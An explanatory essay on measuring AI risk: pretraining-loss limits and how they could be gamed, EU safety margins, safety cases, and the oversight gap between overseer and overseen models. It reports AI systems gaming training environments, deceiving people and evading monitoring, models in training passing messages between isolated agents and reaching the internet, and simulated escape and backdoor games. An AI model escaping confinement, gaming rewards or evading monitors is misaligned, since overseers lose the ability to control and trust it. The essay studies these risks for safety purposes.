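Anthropic's data give the backlog explanation some support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that this difference may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before then while Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, but there is no such reason to expect a slowdown if AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research. Results from a few more models should help distinguish between the two explanations.

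The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat part of the curve too flat. But this couldn't explain the steep fall two years later.

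Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data for models whose weights anyone can download. The three measurements correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code rather than other data makes little difference, at least for these models.

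It is also unclear why capabilities indices show no break in 2026 to match the acceleration. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a short note on December 5, which Techkoll describes. They think models also differ in how effectively they use large numbers of output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Using tokens more effectively raises benchmark scores but hardly changes the base model's loss, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance comes from the base model and how much from the use of output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its research reports.

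The indices and the loss curve had already diverged in the opposite direction in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Someone tracking only loss would have missed this acceleration, just as someone tracking only the index would have missed the one in 2026.

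### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, in part because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He said he was eager to work on common measures, and he valued Pachocki's data because AI companies rarely share such figures. In return, he published Anthropic's own loss curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. He warned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

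Another advantage of basing a limit on loss is that loss can keep falling after a model has solved every task in a benchmark. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A loss limit would account for those gains automatically.

But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can easily make the loss worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intend.

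The last of these is the most serious for safety, because the limit could make models more dangerous. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the artificial environments where it practices tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, connects the argument to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks later deceived people and evaded monitoring. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that Kaplan called his evidence preliminary and circumstantial and said that no solid science of alignment exists yet.

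Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside the waiting periods that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

### Why the limit would have stopped a weaker model first

Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. The last column of the table uses an illustrative limit of 0.89, which nobody has proposed.

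| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Permitted under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, above all the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason. GPT-4.5 gained its advantage mainly from a larger pretraining run, which lowered its loss. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. oaoage reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

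If risk rises with capability, a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher risk, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, designed the index, but other evidence also supports the result. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and nobody thinks the two are equally capable.

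A defender of the limit could reply that GPT-4.5 never received o3's reinforcement learning. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge. On this view, loss measures a model's potential, and GPT-4.5 may have had more potential than o3's base model. Limiting potential makes sense if a poor base model limits the capabilities of every model built on it. Kaplan's pairs don't show how large this effect is, because they include no model that combines GPT-4.5's base with o3's reinforcement learning.

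Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. The fit explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. He estimated that at a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The rise at a fixed loss was therefore 52 percent of the overall rise, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

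If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. If danger begins 20 index points above today's models, new models would reach it in about 18 months without a cap. With a cap, they would reach it in about 35 months, with no change in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to these companies, particularly if a cap left later training as the main way to improve models. Companies would then move researchers and chips to later training, so his figure could easily understate how fast models would improve under a cap.

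### Comparing developers

The same limit could also be stricter for one company than for another. Manheim pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would have a lower loss per token and look closer to any limit on it.

Suppose two developers' models predict the same page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one developer's tokenizer cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,300, the first reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second reports 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. That difference is larger than the amount OpenAI's loss would fall in a year on METR's later trend.

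The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that is the same for both developers, such as the number of characters. Ivanov adjusted the loss this way, and OpenAI's staff told critics that doing so wouldn't be hard. Manheim accepted that the proposal allowed such an adjustment, but thought that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

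Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. The dataset would probably have to stay secret. Companies might cheat on an ordinary benchmark by training on the test, but under a loss limit they would be tempted to leave similar text out of the training data so that the model predicts the test badly.

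### Gaming the number

Developers have so far had good reason to make loss as low as possible, but a limit would reward them for making it look high, which is easy. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, which is as far from the limit as possible.

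Auditors would notice a missing letter, but subtler methods could work. Suppose a developer alters a base model so that at every step it moves 10 percent of its probability to nonsense tokens. Each correct token keeps 90 percent of the probability it had, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The sensible tokens keep their ranking, so the change removes none of the model's knowledge, and a little further training could probably undo it. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, 0.105 is about eight months of progress.

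Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and briefly train the model to bring out abilities a company had hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and either would change what the loss measures. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could surely raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Manheim agreed that deliberately worsening perplexity on a given dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to distort.

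### Unused progress and the case for a limit anyway

Even a company that reported its loss honestly could keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused improvements an overhang. A competitor could steal the improvements, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit rose or it decided to break the rule. Capabilities could then jump close to where they would have been without a limit. If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's curve contains a natural example of such a jump, with two flat years followed by a rapid fall.

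Most ways of slowing AI development create some overhang. A company that moves chips away from research can move them back, and one that delays releases accumulates unreleased models. A loss limit would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capability, because companies could keep using improvements to later training. But that also makes the limit less effective at slowing progress. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the limit.

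They still support the limit. They analyzed a simple version, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judged it good, but worse than other proposals for slowing down. An overhang does net harm only if the later surge does more harm than the extra time does good, and some limits may last or be relaxed only gradually. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and the standard to improve with experience. The limit omits reinforcement learning, which makes it incomplete but not harmful, unless companies treat it as a substitute for other measures. They would like the limit much better if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

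This contradicts Kaplan's argument that a limit on pretraining would steer companies toward the more dangerous kind of training. Both sides agree that more effort would go into reinforcement learning, but they disagree about whether the harm from that would outweigh the benefit of weaker base models. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit.

Larsen and colleagues also don't need loss to work as a safety factor. They worry little about the unknown floor or the lack of a link to practical evaluations because they think the case for slowing down now is already clear. They can use the limit to slow development without knowing how far away the danger is, but a developer claiming to be a safe distance from that danger would need to know what happens at each level of loss.

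### Which abilities appear at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, raised this problem on the day OpenAI published its curve. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Taken literally, this is a little unfair to outsiders, because OpenAI measures loss on private code and had only just released the figures. But even OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

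Loss seems to track ability fairly well. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks models' apparent performance in the real world, and Ivanov's equation predicts index scores closely. But that equation needs the release date as well as the loss, and it predicts an average over many benchmarks for models that already exist. A developer can't use it to find the loss at which a model becomes able to break out of a secure network or design a pathogen. Researchers can often forecast a planned model's loss quite accurately, but predicting its abilities from that loss is much harder.

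A difference in loss has an exact statistical meaning. A model with a loss of 0.70 gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 5 percent more probability than a model at 0.75. In practice, that difference could mean a slightly better writing assistant or an ability nobody had thought to test for. A model with a loss 0.05 above the limit might therefore be comfortably safe or already dangerous. OpenAI's past models are little help in judging which, because those with a loss of about 0.90 had AECI scores ranging from 127 (GPT-4o) to 149 (o3).

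Pachocki treats this ignorance as a reason for a limit. If nobody can predict what will appear in the window, tests for known dangers may miss it, so it is prudent to stop before reaching the window. MIRI's compute cap rests on similar reasoning. Neither argument establishes where the failure point is, so where to set the limit still depends on how much uncertainty one is willing to accept.

Developers could improve that judgment by recording each model's loss next to its results on tests of specific dangerous abilities, before and after reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, which would make a joint record possible. The record would cover only losses that models have already reached, so anyone setting a limit at 0.70 would still have to extrapolate.

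## The EU Code of Practice and margins on estimated risk

Compute, test scores and pretraining loss are all proxies for the chance that a model causes serious harm and the size of that harm, which are what developers want to limit. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate both and leave a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. But the Code doesn't specify the margin's size or unit.

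### What Measure 4.1 requires

The requirement is in Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which became final in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Code gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they meet their legal duties. The AI Act identifies these models mainly by the 10^25 compute threshold.

For each serious risk, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, the developer defines a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer may add other measures to the definition, including estimates of risk. It must also forecast when its models will reach the next tier.

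The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for uncertainty about

- the source of the risk, for example because a model may improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before
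- the safeguards, which someone may get around, switch off or subvert.

Toxicologists put a number on each uncertainty of this kind, whereas the Code only lists them.

A developer could most easily set a margin from the record of past assessments. Suppose a company has made ten estimates of how often attackers would get past its safeguards, and the worst of them later proved too low by a factor of 4. A fourfold margin would have covered all ten. If the next estimate is of the same kind, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst of the eleven, so the same margin would fail about 9 percent of the time. Lowering that to 1 in 1,000 would take a record of 999 assessments, and no AI company has existed long enough to have made that many.

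Before release, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes details of their margins and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. For now, each company decides for itself what counts as an appropriate margin, but the office could eventually work that out by comparing the reports.

### How developers put it into words

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, defines precise tiers. One begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Another begins when a model more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers. On the size of the safety margin, the template mostly repeats the Code's list of uncertainties. The text would allow a company to treat a model with a seven-hour horizon as safely below the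 eight-hour tier, or to start worrying at two hours.

OpenAI signed the Code and published its own version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also treats the abilities found in a single round of testing as a minimum, since better tools may reveal more.

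The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it sets no probability above which OpenAI considers such an incident unacceptable. The company estimates risk using tiers that describe what a model could help someone do, so its margin on risk is in practice another margin on capability.

The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them express an estimate as a range of percentages and euros, a phrase such as "unlikely", or a rating such as "moderate". A safety factor is a ratio, so it can't be calculated from phrases or ratings like these.

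### How much risk is tolerable

With numbers, the calculation would be simple:

safety factor = highest tolerable risk ÷ estimated risk

If a government tolerates a yearly chance of harm of 1 in 10,000 and a developer estimates 1 in 100,000, the safety factor is the ratio of the two, which is 10. Probability has a true zero, and a lower probability of harm is safer by definition, which isn't true of lower compute or loss. But people choose the tolerated probability, and the factor is only as reliable as the developer's estimate.

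Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argue for choosing the top number openly. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do without explaining why that would be too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

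Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reached a similar position in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). They advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and models change quickly. They also advised building in margins for errors in both the estimates and the safeguards. To see how much risk a model adds, they proposed comparing it with a suitable base case. This comparison is sensible, but it requires measuring a small difference between two poorly known probabilities.

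Few people have proposed numbers. As an example, METR's template quotes another framework's limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 65 percent.

Older industries are much stricter. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious damage to the reactor core. In 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. An accident of that size is close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the British figure could serve as the missing probability.

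The comparison with the 10 percent limit is not quite fair, because damage to infrastructure could mean only a local power cut. It also matters whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them together. If ten companies each keep their risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the public's risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers who cannot observe a rare accident directly break it into steps and estimate each one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, looked at benchmark scores and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. A simulation then drew repeatedly from these estimates to produce a range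 of outcomes. In simplified form,

yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A developer can use a model like this to work out how large a margin it needs. The table shows the safety factor a developer would need to be 95 percent confident that the true risk is below the tolerable level, if the errors in the four factors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The error sizes are illustrative.

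| Typical error in each factor | Typical error in the result | Safety factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 10 |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 37 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,950 |

Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic. If the same experts estimate all four factors and share a mistaken view of how useful AI is to criminals, their errors will be in the same direction and multiply without cancelling. A threefold error in each factor then becomes an 81-fold error overall, and the developer needs a safety factor of about 1,400 instead of 37.

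This is still the best available answer to what margin is appropriate, because anyone who disagrees can dispute a particular input. It should work best for ordinary cybercrime, where police and insurers have records of attacks and losses. For an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, most of the inputs are opinions.

### Three million trials

Testing seems to offer a way around expert opinion. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

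(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N

Three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The same rule can be used to calculate how much experience would be needed to support the limits in other industries.

| Event | Highest rate | Clean record needed |
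|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled damage to infrastructure (METR's quoted example) | 1 in 10 a year | about 30 years |
| Accident with 50 or more deaths (UK) | 1 in 5,000 a year | 15,000 years |
| Damage to a reactor core (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to build up that last record. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish such rates for flight software. Regulators rely heavily on backup systems, analysis of the design and strict rules for how engineers write and check the software.

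The nuclear record is a reason for caution about relying on calculation instead. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American guideline, although the reactors differed greatly in design and regulation.

Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI company can run three million trials, since a popular model has more conversations than that in a day. But the trials have to be independent and resemble the situations in which a disaster could happen, and they seldom meet these conditions.

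Testers usually run a limited number of scenarios many times over. Suppose they reach three million trials by running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, as METR found with its software tasks. A standard correction for such clusters is

effective trials = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the three million trials are worth about 6,000. They support a failure rate of roughly 1 in 2,000, not one in a million.

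When a system has attackers, there is no fixed failure probability p to estimate, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They search for one that works and then share it, so a flaw that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion conversations can become one that someone triggers every time.

Tests also differ from use in ways that matter for the worst outcomes. Models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. Companies also give models new tools and run them on a scale that no test covered. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about fluids. When the company replaces a model after a few months, the new model starts with no track record.

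A large number of conversations doesn't make a yearly limit much easier to support either. If a model has a billion conversations a year, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year allows one disaster in five trillion conversations. Supporting that limit takes 15 trillion conversations without a disaster, which is again 15,000 years of use.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer instead starts with a claim, such as that a model can't escape its test environment and do serious harm. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, which can include test results. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and nuclear operators also use them.

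OpenAI began to adopt the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. The paper called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation.

The guidelines cover training a model to behave as intended, confining it in a sandbox, and monitoring it. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate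 the case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release, according to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: alignment, confinement, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring.

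Multiplying the failure rates of the four layers gives the rate at which all four fail together only if they fail independently. If each layer fails once in 100 times, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million. But if a single cause defeats all four once in 1,000 times, the true rate is about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 times the calculated rate.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how easily this happens. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to an internal service that the company used for fetching software packages, which let them pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also reached the internet through the same service, so it undid two separations.

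Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the safety of critical computer systems, had warned about this sort of gap in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worried that AI developers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A safety case about a model and its sandbox would have left out the package service. They also thought that developers had said too little about which risks are tolerable and had no theory for predicting a model's behavior. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software, and applying more of the everyday methods doesn't make them rigorous enough.

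Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a style of safety case called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons a step in the argument might be false. OpenAI's dissent report serves much the same purpose, but it is a weaker check than an outside regulator because the dissenter works for the company whose training run is at stake.

### Whether a safety case can state a margin

A safety case can include a margin wherever one of its claims concerns something measurable, such as time. On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the training job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and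 has built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The corresponding safety factor is the time a model needs to do serious harm divided by the time taken to detect and stop the model. If the harm took an hour, the September response would have had a factor of about 0.4. With the same detection time and a 35-second stop, the factor would have been 3.8. Nearly all the remaining delay would then be in detection, so an even faster stop would hardly help. This factor is a real ratio of two times, but the hour is a guess, and the factor is meaningless for an escape that the monitors never notice.

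A margin for the whole case is harder to justify, because the argument itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) worked through the consequences in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of a disaster is one in a million, a hundred times below a tolerable level of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The total is

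0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. The hundredfold margin has disappeared, and almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the case is mistaken. Making the claimed risk even smaller would change nothing. Hansson's engineer fitted the lifeboats for the same reason.

Doubt about an argument can sometimes be reduced enough to matter, and aviation depends on this. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, showed how a good argument and a modest test record reinforce each other. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent confident before any trials that a system has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for some period without failing. Even on the worst assumption about the other 10 percent, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is at least 97 percent. Without the argument, a reviewer who initially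 considered every failure rate equally likely could put that chance at only about 50 percent.

The method requires credible initial confidence of 90 percent that a system has no dangerous fault. Reviewers can reach that level for a small flight-control program because they can read every line and prove that the code has certain properties. Nobody can read a large language model that way, and attackers have found ways around the safeguards of many models, so confidence that such a model has no dangerous fault is close to zero. A developer could more plausibly make a strong case for the sandbox and the stop mechanism, which are conventional software.

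## The capability gap between overseer and overseen system

A stop mechanism is useful only if a person or another AI system notices that something is wrong. Whether this overseer notices depends on how capable it is compared with the system it checks. Of the quantities proposed for AI, this comparison is the closest to the ratio of a bridge's strength to its load. The overseer's ability corresponds to the strength, and the overseen system's ability to defeat oversight corresponds to the load. If researchers could measure both on one scale, a regulator could require the first to be two or ten times the second.

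In practice, the overseer may be less capable than the system it oversees. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In an encouraging early result, people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without help. But the study did not measure how large the capability gap could grow before oversight failed.

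### Elo ratings as a common scale

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed such a measure. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and they rate both sides with the Elo system from chess, which infers strength from wins and losses:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer) ÷ 400))

E is a player's rating. Two players with equal ratings each win half their games. A 400-point gap gives the stronger player odds of ten to one, so an overseer rated 400 points below the system it oversees wins 1 game in 11, or 9.1 percent.

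Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, like the scores on Epoch AI's index, but a difference between two ratings converts directly into odds, which are a ratio:

safety factor = 10^((E_overseer − E_opponent) ÷ 400)

Unlike a bridge's safety factor, one based on Elo ratings determines the chance of failure by itself, because the ratings describe how often each side wins. An overseer with a factor of 10 still fails 1 time in 11. To fail only once in 1,000 games, it needs a factor of 999, or a lead of about 1,200 Elo points.

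A developer would want to predict these odds from a model's general capability, before the model can defeat anyone. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that skill at a particular game stays flat until a model has the minimum ability to play, just as a toddler loses every game of chess. Skill then rises in a straight line with general capability and levels off when there is nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always tie. Results from a simple counting game roughly matched this pattern.

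The overseer's chance of winning depends heavily on the slope of the line relating general capability to skill. If each point of general capability adds only half a point of skill on both sides, and equally capable players are evenly matched, a gap of 400 points in general capability becomes a skill gap of 200. The weaker overseer then wins 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent at a skill gap of 400.

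### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games, with each model taking both roles where possible. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 general points ahead.

| Game | Overseer's job | Effect of general capability on skill | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer by discussion and vote | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
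| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judge improves, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a deliberate flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitor improves, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate looks the safest, but its 51.7 percent success rate is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing, so it provides almost no oversight.

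The percentages are also extrapolations. The tested models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side's skill levels off there.

In Debate and Wargames, the capability gap may be the wrong quantity to use as a safety factor. If a more capable opponent plays no better, the result of a single check depends on how good the overseer is and hardly on the gap. A regulator would then gain more by requiring a strong overseer than by requiring a small gap.

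The games are also much simpler than real work. The opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to. In Backdoor Code, the flaws were often obvious to humans, and more capable attackers did better only because more of their altered programs worked, not because the flaws in those programs were harder to spot. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided who won. The same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12 percent of the game's transcripts, so the scores partly reflect how that model tends to write stories. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one.

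### Chains of overseers

One response to a large gap is to cross it in small steps. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

The calculation is simplest when each general point adds one point of skill on both sides. Let G be the total gap and A the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general capability. If the gap is divided into n equal steps and every check has to succeed,

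P(success) = [1 + 10^((G/n − A) ÷ 400)]^(−n)

For a total gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Number of checks | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal capability | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Smaller steps make each check easier, but every additional check is another chance to fail. When the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a chain of four checks works best, but it raises the success rate from 9 percent to only 33 percent. Without an advantage, a chain does worse than a single check, so chains help mainly where the task already favors the overseer. For a chain of four to fail only once in 1,000 attempts, each check could fail only about once in 4,000, which requires a lead of about 1,440 points at every step.

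The formula multiplies the success rates as though the checks were independent. Engels and colleagues note that real checks may depend on one another, which could compound errors or reduce them. Compounding seems more worrying, because a system that wrongly passes one check becomes the overseer in the next.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues suggest that the same method, applied to more realistic games, could estimate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

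The constant describes one attempt at oversight. If developers repeat the attempt at intervals of τ, and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where p is the Compton constant. With one attempt a month, a constant of 10 percent gives a half-life of less than seven months, and a constant of 1 percent gives nearly six years. Compton's figure of 3 in 100,000 gives about 1,900 years. But a half-life is a lenient standard for a catastrophe, and even at Compton's figure the total risk would exceed 1 in 1,000 after less than three years.

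The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. It also reported a call for AI companies to make such calculations themselves. Oversight failed at about the same rate in three of the four games at a gap of 400 Elo points. The call is reasonable, but a credible calculation cannot yet be based on these games, because the failure rates come from simple games and extrapolated lines, and nobody knows how many Elo points would separate a superintelligent system from its overseers.

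### Whether general capability predicts oversight skill

A later experiment used time horizons instead of Elo ratings. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI agents did an assigned software task and also tried to complete a small side task without alerting a monitor, another AI model. METR set each monitor's alarm to go off in 5 percent of innocent runs. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted fairly well how often the agent succeeded unnoticed.

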